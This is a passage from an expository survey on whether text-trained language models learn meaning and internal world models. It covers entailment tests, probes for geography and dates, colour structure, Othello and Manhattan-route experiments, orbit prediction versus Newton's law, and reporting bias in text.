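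The table also suggests that a sentence could score zero without following from x if it both adds information, which raises the score, and partly contradicts x, which lowers it. "Both are over thirty years old" might be an example, since it would be very informative if true but is false of nearly all pairs of cats. Merrill and colleagues acknowledged in an erratum, which the 2024 paper summarises, that a score of zero can also mean that y nearly contradicts x. The claim that the score is zero exactly when y follows from x therefore holds only if such pairs are excluded.

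Applying the test to raw counts would take an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21, because they assume that a writer of English has about twenty likely choices for each word.

A language model should help with the test because it can assign probabilities to sentences that nobody has written. But the test also needs p(yy), the probability of sentence y appearing twice in a row, and people rarely repeat sentences this way. A model can therefore get p(yy) badly wrong with almost no effect on its cross-entropy. Merrill and colleagues got the test to work, imperfectly, in an artificial language with three possible states of the world and seven utterances. In that language, a simple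 model that predicted each utterance from the previous two separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than raw counts did.

The same paper proves a more general result for any kind of speaker and any relation between meanings, such as entailment or contradiction. Suppose two ways of assigning meanings to sentences disagree about which sentences stand in the relation. A test based only on text probabilities can detect the relation exactly when every such pair of assignments gives different probabilities to at least one text. The proof gives no method for constructing the test, and there may be no way to compute it.

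These theorems are about relations between sentences, so they do not supply the grounding that the octopus lacked.

### Why people repeat themselves

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tried the entailment test on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Meta's Llama. They used large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailed or not. The test scores distinguished entailed pairs from the others much better than chance, but far from perfectly. Models that predicted ordinary text better tended to do better on these collections. In one model, performance on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training.

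But in the test, entailed sentences scored higher than the others. In theory they should have scored lower, because speakers avoid saying what their listeners can already infer. The predicted direction held for only a few constructions, such as "I saw James" followed by "I saw James or Olivia".

To find out why, the researchers looked for entailed sentences in books, Wikipedia, news stories, online reviews and answers to questions. They used two classifiers, then a manual check, to see whether the first five sentences in a run of six entailed the sixth. This was true of 0.24% of the Wikipedia sentences and 1.88% of those in one news collection. The paper roughly estimates that speakers who always avoided redundancy would write such a sentence at most about once in 22,000 sentences.

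About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions. One reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer's "Fairly disappointed in the oysters" after several sentences about what was wrong with them. A Wikipedia article on a fossil animal presented the evidence and then concluded which group the animal probably belonged to.

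Merrill and colleagues considered two explanations for why the test worked backwards. People might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something the first time, but this is probably not the main reason, because a version of the test that corrected for it still worked backwards. Alternatively, explaining a conclusion might make it easier to take in, which reduces the effort of stating it. This could reverse the test, but the paper does not fully explain why some constructions kept the original direction. The models might also be systematically misestimating the probabilities.

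The result supports the general theorem better than the specific formula. Entailment affects what people write, and models learn that effect, but a reader who trusted the simplified account of conversation would have drawn the wrong conclusion from that effect. The researchers could tell which direction was right because people had already labelled the pairs.

### Places and dates inside trained models

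Researchers can look for information about the world in text probabilities or in a model's internal activity. They examine internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas trained to extract a piece of information from it.

Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the internal activity at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude from this activity, and tested it on names they had held back. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for the dates when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when newspaper headlines appeared.

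Each probe's score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.91 on world places but only 0.36 on New York City. More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better.

A high score does not prove that the model has a map, because the model might represent only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn where the countries are from its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with a whole country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07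 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places but not in the right position.

This is roughly what the four-city example would suggest. The model has some arrangement of places, and the probe learns from labelled examples how to convert it into latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call this evidence weak, because the model could also have a hierarchy of regions larger or smaller than countries.

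Another worry is that a place's name may reveal its location. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained predictors only on the short sequences of letters in each name, without using a language model. These predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for world places. Garg calculated that the probe, with an R² of 0.91, covered (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the remaining distance to a perfect score.

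| What the probe predicts | R² from spelling | R² from Llama-2 70B | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

The evidence for a world map survives this check, but the evidence for a map of New York does not, because names there often include a borough or a number, which could explain the whole score. Garg notes that a better spelling-based predictor would reduce all the shares in the last column.

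A model might contain a genuine map and not use it. To test this for time, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model unfinished sentences about a famous song, film and book, each ending in "was written in 19", and held the unit's activity at different levels. This changed the predicted next token for all three works, so the unit at least influences the model's output about dates.

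Gurnee and Tegmark say that a map and a timeline are ingredients of a world model but do not by themselves describe how one event leads to another.

### Colours and pictures

Colour is a harder test than geography because people learn it by looking. In Michael's version of the octopus story, the animal worked out how colour words relate to one another before it saw any colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models trained only on text do something similar.

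The researchers started from 330 colour samples that 51 Americans had named. Each sample has a position in a three-dimensional colour space, whose axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. Distances in this space roughly match how different two colours look to people. The researchers then compared how similar 18 common colour words are to each other in this space with how similar the same words are inside three language models, including BERT.

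When the models processed the words in sentences, the best layers reached rank correlations of around 0.25. Leaving ties aside, this means that the model and the colour space agree about 62% of the time on which of two randomly chosen pairs of colours is more alike, compared with 50% for chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. BERT represents violet as close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and gray, as people do.

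The effect is real but modest, and much of it does not require a large model. Abdou and colleagues got a correlation of 0.17 from counts of which words occur within three words of each colour term, and 0.23 from an older method that gives each word a single fixed representation. In a second test, they used a linear formula to predict each colour's position in colour space from the word's representation. The formula explained up to 78 percentage points more of the variation than it did with shuffled colours, compared with up to 72 points when it used simple counts.

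Newer studies compare models of text directly with models of images. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, named after Plato's ideal forms. Their evidence is that as language and vision models get larger, they match more closely in which things they represent as similar. To measure this, researchers can take a set of captioned images, find each caption's nearest neighbours in the language model and each image's nearest neighbours in the vision model, and count how many match.

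Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the result, which came from 1,024 pairs of texts and images. They found that the two kinds of model share coarse structure, but that neither stronger language models nor richer captions brought finer agreement. Among recent models, agreement also levelled off as language models got stronger. Agreement fell when images and texts were not matched one to one, as they usually aren't outside a curated dataset. They see no evidence that the models are converging on one shared representation.

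*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports more favourable evidence from November 2026. For each word, the researchers found the direction of internal activity that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. These directions largely matched between text-only models and vision models after a rotation. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the internal activity for one region of an image in a model that describes pictures. The model's description of the object in that region changed to match the word. The same kind of transfer changed an image generator's output, and it worked both to and from an image classifier trained without text.

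These findings are compatible. Changing which object a model reports requires fairly coarse agreement, about categories of objects, whereas Koepke and colleagues looked for finer agreement and did not find it. Text-only training therefore seems to capture a good deal about how visible things are grouped but much less about how individual scenes differ.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging towards. It could be the world itself, but image and language models may also agree partly because they learned from the same human choices about what to photograph and write about.

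### Worlds that would produce the same text

If two states of the world give every possible text the same probability, no amount of text can distinguish them. An example is our world and its exact mirror image, including mirrored physics, where people use "right" for the side we call left. They would write "most people are right-handed", just as we do. All their text would be identical to ours, so a model trained on it could not distinguish the two worlds.

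Most ambiguities are easier to resolve with more text. Suppose that 70% of answers about the museum would be "yes" if it opened on Mondays, and 69% if it did not. A few hundred answers would reveal almost nothing, but about 30,000 would usually be enough to tell whether it opens on Mondays, provided that the writers answered independently and the reader knew both percentages. If many writers copied one another, it could take far more answers.

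However, the reader rarely knows such percentages. The earlier table of three museums showed that honest reports of a changing schedule can produce the same 70% as mistaken reports of a fixed one. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is general. Many different states can lead to similar descriptions, so more text may not reveal the true state unless the learner has some reason to favour certain states over others. They don't prove this, and the problem will be more serious for some topics than for others. A preference for simple explanations, which Guerzhoy suggested for the octopus, can give the learner a reason to favour certain states.

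### The secret number

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on learning meaning from text. They build on the debate about whether a system could learn what programs do from unit tests. Their hypothetical learner gets more help than any real text would provide, because it can choose two expressions and a context and be told whether the expressions have the same value there.

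If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, this is enough. To evaluate "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and uses that string's position as the label. Every other expression equal to four gets the same label. The learner can then tell which expressions are equal, but nothing connects the label to four actual objects.

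The method fails when a name can have different values in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of programming languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. The function leq checks whether a number n is less than M. The learner can query leq for any finite number of values of n.

Suppose the learner has tried values up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. M could be infinite, which would make leq always true, or it could be 1,001, which would make leq false for every n from 1,001 upwards. The learner got the same answers in both languages, so it represents leq the same way for both and must be wrong about at least one of them. If it asks more questions, the same problem arises at a larger number.

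The proof is sound, but it shows less about text than its title suggests. The difficulty comes from drawing a conclusion about infinitely many cases from finitely many observations, and a learner that could see and handle objects would have the same difficulty. The proof also requires perfect performance in every context. If n never goes above a million, about twenty well-chosen questions are enough to find where the answers change, or to establish that they never do. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely.

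The 2021 limit is also compatible with the positive theorem from 2022, because the earlier paper allows only a finite number of questions, while the later one assumes perfect knowledge of the probability of every text. A real language model fits neither setting, since it has a large but finite sample of text and needs to be right often but not always.

### What grounding adds

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a common worry that, without grounding, the representations of systems that learn only from text are "untethered from reality" and have meaning only for an outside interpreter. The probes for place seem to fit this description, since Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the latitudes and longitudes that turned a model's internal activity into a map.

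But the structure of a representation limits how it can be interpreted. There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to match 18 colour words with 18 colours. If the matching were arbitrary, a random one should fit a model's similarities between the words about as well as the true one, but random matchings did worse in experiments by Abdou and colleagues. The correlation they found is too weak to identify the true matching, though the more accurately a model captures the relations between words, the fewer matchings will fit.

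Whether a model that fits text well enough would capture meaning depends partly on how meaning is defined. Merrill and colleagues say that an ideal language model encodes the meaning of sentences in an "inferentialist" sense, because it captures which sentences follow from which. This leaves out the main part of meaning for people who define it as a link between words and things.

The disagreement matters more for identifying things and acting on them than for answering questions in text. A system could write flawless instructions for turning a valve to the right without linking the word "right" to a direction in space. If engineers connected it to a robot arm with unlabelled motors, it would have an even chance of turning the valve the wrong way, and one demonstration would be enough to correct it.

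## Whether models learn the process behind the data or shortcuts

The probes that recovered latitudes from Llama-2 showed that the model contained information about places, but a program can contain information that has no effect on its output. A system's internal world model is a representation that tracks the state and rules of whatever the data describe, and that the system also uses to make predictions.

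Many researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that it now covers video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a minimal definition, under which a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear formula, turns its internal state into a simplified picture of the world. They also define what it means for the picture to be learned, causal and nontrivial. They don't require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions, so it could meet their definition and still fail in unfamiliar situations.

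Three kinds of evidence therefore matter:

- Reading out: a simple probe can recover the state of the world from the network's internal activity.
- Editing: when researchers change the representation, the predictions change as they should if the world had changed in that way.
- New cases: the network's behaviour still fits the world model on tasks or in situations unlike its training data.

The clearest experiments use small networks trained from scratch on sequences from a world whose rules the researchers know exactly.

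### Why accurate prediction is not enough

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal if the column has space. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 squares high, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

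Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves in every state, it also allows exactly the legal sequences of any length. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, but it does not extend to models that are nearly perfect. Suppose, in a game where players drop discs into columns, that two boards differ only in the first column, which has three free squares on one board and five on the other. The legal next moves are the same on both boards. They stay the same until players have added three more discs to that column, however many moves they make elsewhere. A fourth disc there is then legal on one board and illegal on the other. A test that checks only the next move will therefore miss a model that treats the two original boards as the same.

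### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "F4". Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network was not given the rules or the board, so it could learn the layout, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4, only from patterns in the moves.

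One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another version learned from about 112,000 championship games and made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Li and colleagues checked whether the network had memorised games by removing every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, from the synthetic training set. The error rate was still 0.02%.

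They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a probe at the same layer of an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%.

In the more important experiment, Li and colleagues edited the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to those boards, so the network must compute legal moves from something that works like a board.

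*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. They were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for these categories classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activations changed its moves. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong variable.

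Nanda and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

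*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on Othello, all seven had learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar. The result therefore does not depend on one small network, though it still covers only models trained on Othello.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

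Vafa and colleagues built a harder test from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". They trained networks on three kinds of route: 2.9 million shortest paths between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, 31 million paths between such points that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and 91 million random walks across the map.

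Each of the three networks gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The compression test covers longer stretches of a route. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can continue in the same ways even if they arrived by different roads, so Vafa and colleagues checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both routes. In a separate test, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with a random legal one.

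| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A network with the true street map would score 1 on compression and 100% in every detour column.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their method added a false street only when a route could not be explained without one. The maps still contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes, matching the error rate of the network trained on random walks. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors did not explain the network's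 distorted map.

The same tests confirmed the result for Othello-GPT, but only for the version trained on random games. That version scored 0.98 on compression, and its games stayed legal no matter how many of its moves were replaced at random. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when 10% of its moves were replaced. Expert games leave out most of the positions that the rules allow, just as shortest paths leave out most of the possible turns. In both Othello and street navigation, models learned the rules better from random games and routes than from expert games and shortest paths, though there was also far more random data.

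### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random walks and reached a different diagnosis. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. Linear probes also recovered the right next intersection for 89.2% of the legal moves from intersections left out of the probes' training.

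They then "teleported" the taxi by replacing the network's representation of the current intersection with that of an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when a random intersection was inserted instead. This network has a faithful map by the standards of reading out and editing its representations.

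According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network goes wrong because its representation of the taxi's position fails. The representations of over 4,500 intersections overlap because they share a small space. On long rides that are still far from the destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map. A similar problem caused the poor compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the network represented both routes as ending at the correct intersection, but 94 pairs still failed the test because the continuations went wrong later, on difficult stretches of road.

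To test this explanation, they strengthened the correct position after every move:

| Test of the network trained on random walks | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Success despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The correction helps on every test, but much of the failure remains in two of them, so either the correction was incomplete or something besides the taxi's position also goes wrong.

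The original conclusion is much better supported for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Both networks do track the compass direction of the destination, which is useful for choosing a turn but does not amount to a map.

The training objective matters too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several tokens ahead. This made the internal states of different routes to the same future more alike, but it also led the networks to learn streets that do not exist. For example, a simple model was trained only on the routes A–C–E and B–D–E. Training it to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D, which was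 in neither route, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by also training the network to predict its own later internal states. On the Manhattan data, the network then produced more legal routes and was more resistant to disturbances.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

The Othello and taxi experiments mostly test a network on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what a network carries over to a new task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. A network that had found Newton's laws should quickly learn other quantities that depend on them.

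Any learner that generalises from a few examples must prefer some patterns to others, and these preferences are called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues measure them with an inductive bias probe, which is a retraining procedure and does not read internal activity:

1. Choose a world model to test, which assigns a state φ(x) to each sequence x. In Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board.
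2. Make many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state. For instance, give each board a random label of 0 or 1, so that two lists of moves leading to the same board always have the same label.
3. Retrain a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions m(x) for sequences outside the dataset.

If the network generalises by state, two sequences with the same state should get the same prediction, and sequences with different states should often get different ones. For binary labels, the two scores start from these probabilities:

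$$P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \qquad P\big(m(x) \neq m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

The unseen boards have no single correct answer, so the probe measures consistency across datasets instead of accuracy. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

In the orbit experiment, a network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of planets from 10 million simulated sequences, each describing a sun with one to ten planets. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside the training set, and it could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

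The probe used 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The retrained networks often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Next, Vafa and colleagues retrained the network to predict the force of gravity itself, which follows Newton's law:

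$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network received the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the predicted forces. It returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was

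$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which does not even include the distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law all five times. The search method was therefore capable of finding the law.

One possible objection is that a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network could predict orbits perfectly without any information about that mass, even though it appears in the force law. Two features of the study limit this objection. In the larger version, the retraining data included the force at two points on every test orbit, so the network only had to infer how the force changes with distance. Vafa and colleagues also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do affect their visible motion, and again got a nonsensical formula.

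The probe also suggested what networks learn instead. On Othello, a network whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. For different boards with the same legal moves, the second score fell to 0.46. The network had apparently learned to group boards by what a player can do next. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. The taxi network also contains a detailed map, and the grouping limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections.

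Pretraining on Othello still helped with new tasks. When retrained to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that had not first learned to predict moves. The low probe scores therefore mean that the network does not tend to rely on the board when it learns from few examples, though it may still be able to use information about the board.

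### From Kepler to Newton

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton*. They attributed the orbit experiment's failure to three of its features and changed each one.

Liu and colleagues start with how the network turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The tokens' representations start out random, so neighbouring intervals are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn their order from data. When Liu and colleagues examined the released network, they could recover a coordinate from its token's representation with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, a network has little chance of learning a law that depends on them. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of intervals required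 about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

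But Newton's law still did not appear clearly. With the previous 100 positions as input, probes recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force, so the network had learned Kepler's solution. When Liu and colleagues reduced the input to two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

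Newton's laws suggest why two positions are enough. If Δt is a short time between observations, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a}_t$$

where **a** is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only the current and previous positions can work out everything on the right except the acceleration. It cannot fit an ellipse to a long history, so it has to compute something very close to the force.

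Newtonian forces appeared only after researchers who knew the answer had designed the task to require them. The new setting was also easier, with one planet, a fixed sun and the same solar mass in every example, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence comes from linear probes, which show that the force can be read from the network's activations, but not that the network would use Newton's law to generalise to a new task, which was the original question.

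The Newtonian network also predicted orbits less accurately than the Keplerian one, which used a longer history and so averaged out more of the noise. The early sun-centred models of the planets had the same disadvantage in accuracy. The ellipse is a true pattern, but it is a shortcut in that it applies only to undisturbed orbits. Neither training set penalised this shortcut, because the simulations left out the pull of planets on one another.

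### What carries over to large models

The small networks show that training only on next-token prediction can produce an internal world model that passes both reading-out and editing tests, so the content claim is false as a claim about all such systems. They also show that this training can fail to produce one, even when the predictions are almost perfect. We can't infer from either result how often a large language model represents the process behind a given kind of text.

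Large models differ from these networks in ways that could make them more or less likely to learn the underlying process. The taxi network was trained without a street directory and the orbit network without a physics textbook, whereas a large model's training text includes maps, rules and Newton's law itself. That text also describes the same things from many angles, which may partly serve the purpose that random walks served in Manhattan. But people mostly write about sensible routes and plausible situations, and no writer covers every state of the world the way a simulator can.

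Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit experiment on three large models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other times. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training text included a great deal about gravity. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. The result suggests that a model can fail to apply a law to unlabelled data even when the law is in its training text, but it is weak evidence about newer models.

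The taxi study included an older test that used seating puzzles with three people and three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" describe the same arrangement, so any further statement should be possible after both or neither. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated such pairs consistently in only 21% of cases.

More recent work on large models distinguishes having a representation from using it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" if a probe can read it but it does not affect the model's response. They tested whether models can learn a new structure from the prompt and then use it for another task. Frontier reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, had limited success, though the structure they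 had encoded sometimes helped them.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt get models to use such representations. A model has to infer from observations how a set of points is connected, then carry out a task such as moving two steps to the right. As with the map of four cities, the observations do not fix which direction is right, but a few examples can show it. Some apparent failures to use a world model may therefore come from an unclear task, and a fair test has to give the model enough information to identify the task.

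## When writers mention the unusual more than the usual

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. Murders are rare but appear often in newspapers and novels, while people breathe thousands of times a day and almost never write about it. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times.

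Their other counts from the same text show the same pattern. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. For travel accidents, Gordon and Van Durme could set the text beside official figures for the United States in 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions of crashes in web text | Mentions per crash |
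|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The web text also covers crashes in other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough guide. A motorcycle is about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile, but a reader who judged danger by counting mentions would think planes were more dangerous.

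Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, as Grice's principles of conversation recommend, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write about what interests people. These two tendencies can conflict. Brown hair is ordinary, but people describing someone often mention it anyway, and "brown hair" is more frequent in the web text than "red hair". Red hair is still mentioned far more often than its share of the population would predict.

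Reporting bias can lead to false conclusions even when every report is true. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in its database were famous.

### Correcting for what writers leave out

Suppose writers see 10,000 bananas, of which 95% are yellow and 5% are green. They mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones.

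| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas seen | 9,500 | 500 |
| Share whose colour writers state | 1% | 40% |
| Statements of colour | 95 | 200 |
| Share of all statements | 32% | 68% |

When writers give a banana's colour, they call it green about 68% of the time, and a perfect model of their text reproduces that figure. A model that instead gave the true proportion of green bananas, 5%, would get a worse training score, as in the example of the museum's opening days.

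The true proportion is still recoverable. The share of statements depends on how common each colour is and on how often writers report it, which is part of the writing process. Dividing by the reporting rates leaves only the first factor:

$$P(\text{yellow}) = \frac{95 / 0.01}{95 / 0.01 + 200 / 0.40} = \frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 500} = 95\%$$

Dividing the number of times an event is mentioned by the rate at which writers report such events gives an estimate of how often it happens. A model that has learned writers' habits could make this correction, but a program that only counts mentions lacks the reporting rates it would need.

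A learner can't work out those rates from the counts alone. If 68% of bananas were green and writers stated the colour of 2.95% of all bananas, whatever the colour, they would produce the same 95 statements of "yellow" and 200 of "green". To rule out that possibility, a learner needs other kinds of sentences, and Gordon and Van Durme suggest several that reveal what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, a shopper's complaint that bananas were "still green" would imply that green bananas normally change colour. Gordon and Van Durme don't think such sentences solve the whole problem, since references to a plane that crashed still outnumber references to a plane that landed.

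The wording of the prompt also matters. A perfect text model might give "green" a probability of 68% after "On the table lay a banana that was" and close to 0% after "Most bananas are", because writers finish the two sentences differently. Both would be correct predictions of text, but it would be a mistake to read the first as an estimate of how many bananas are green.

### The colours of 521 objects

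Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested whether models make this correction. In a large collection of digitised books, they found "green banana" about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana". They then asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. Of these objects, 198, such as carrots, had one typical colour; 208, such as apples, had a few; and 115, such as shirts, could be almost any colour.

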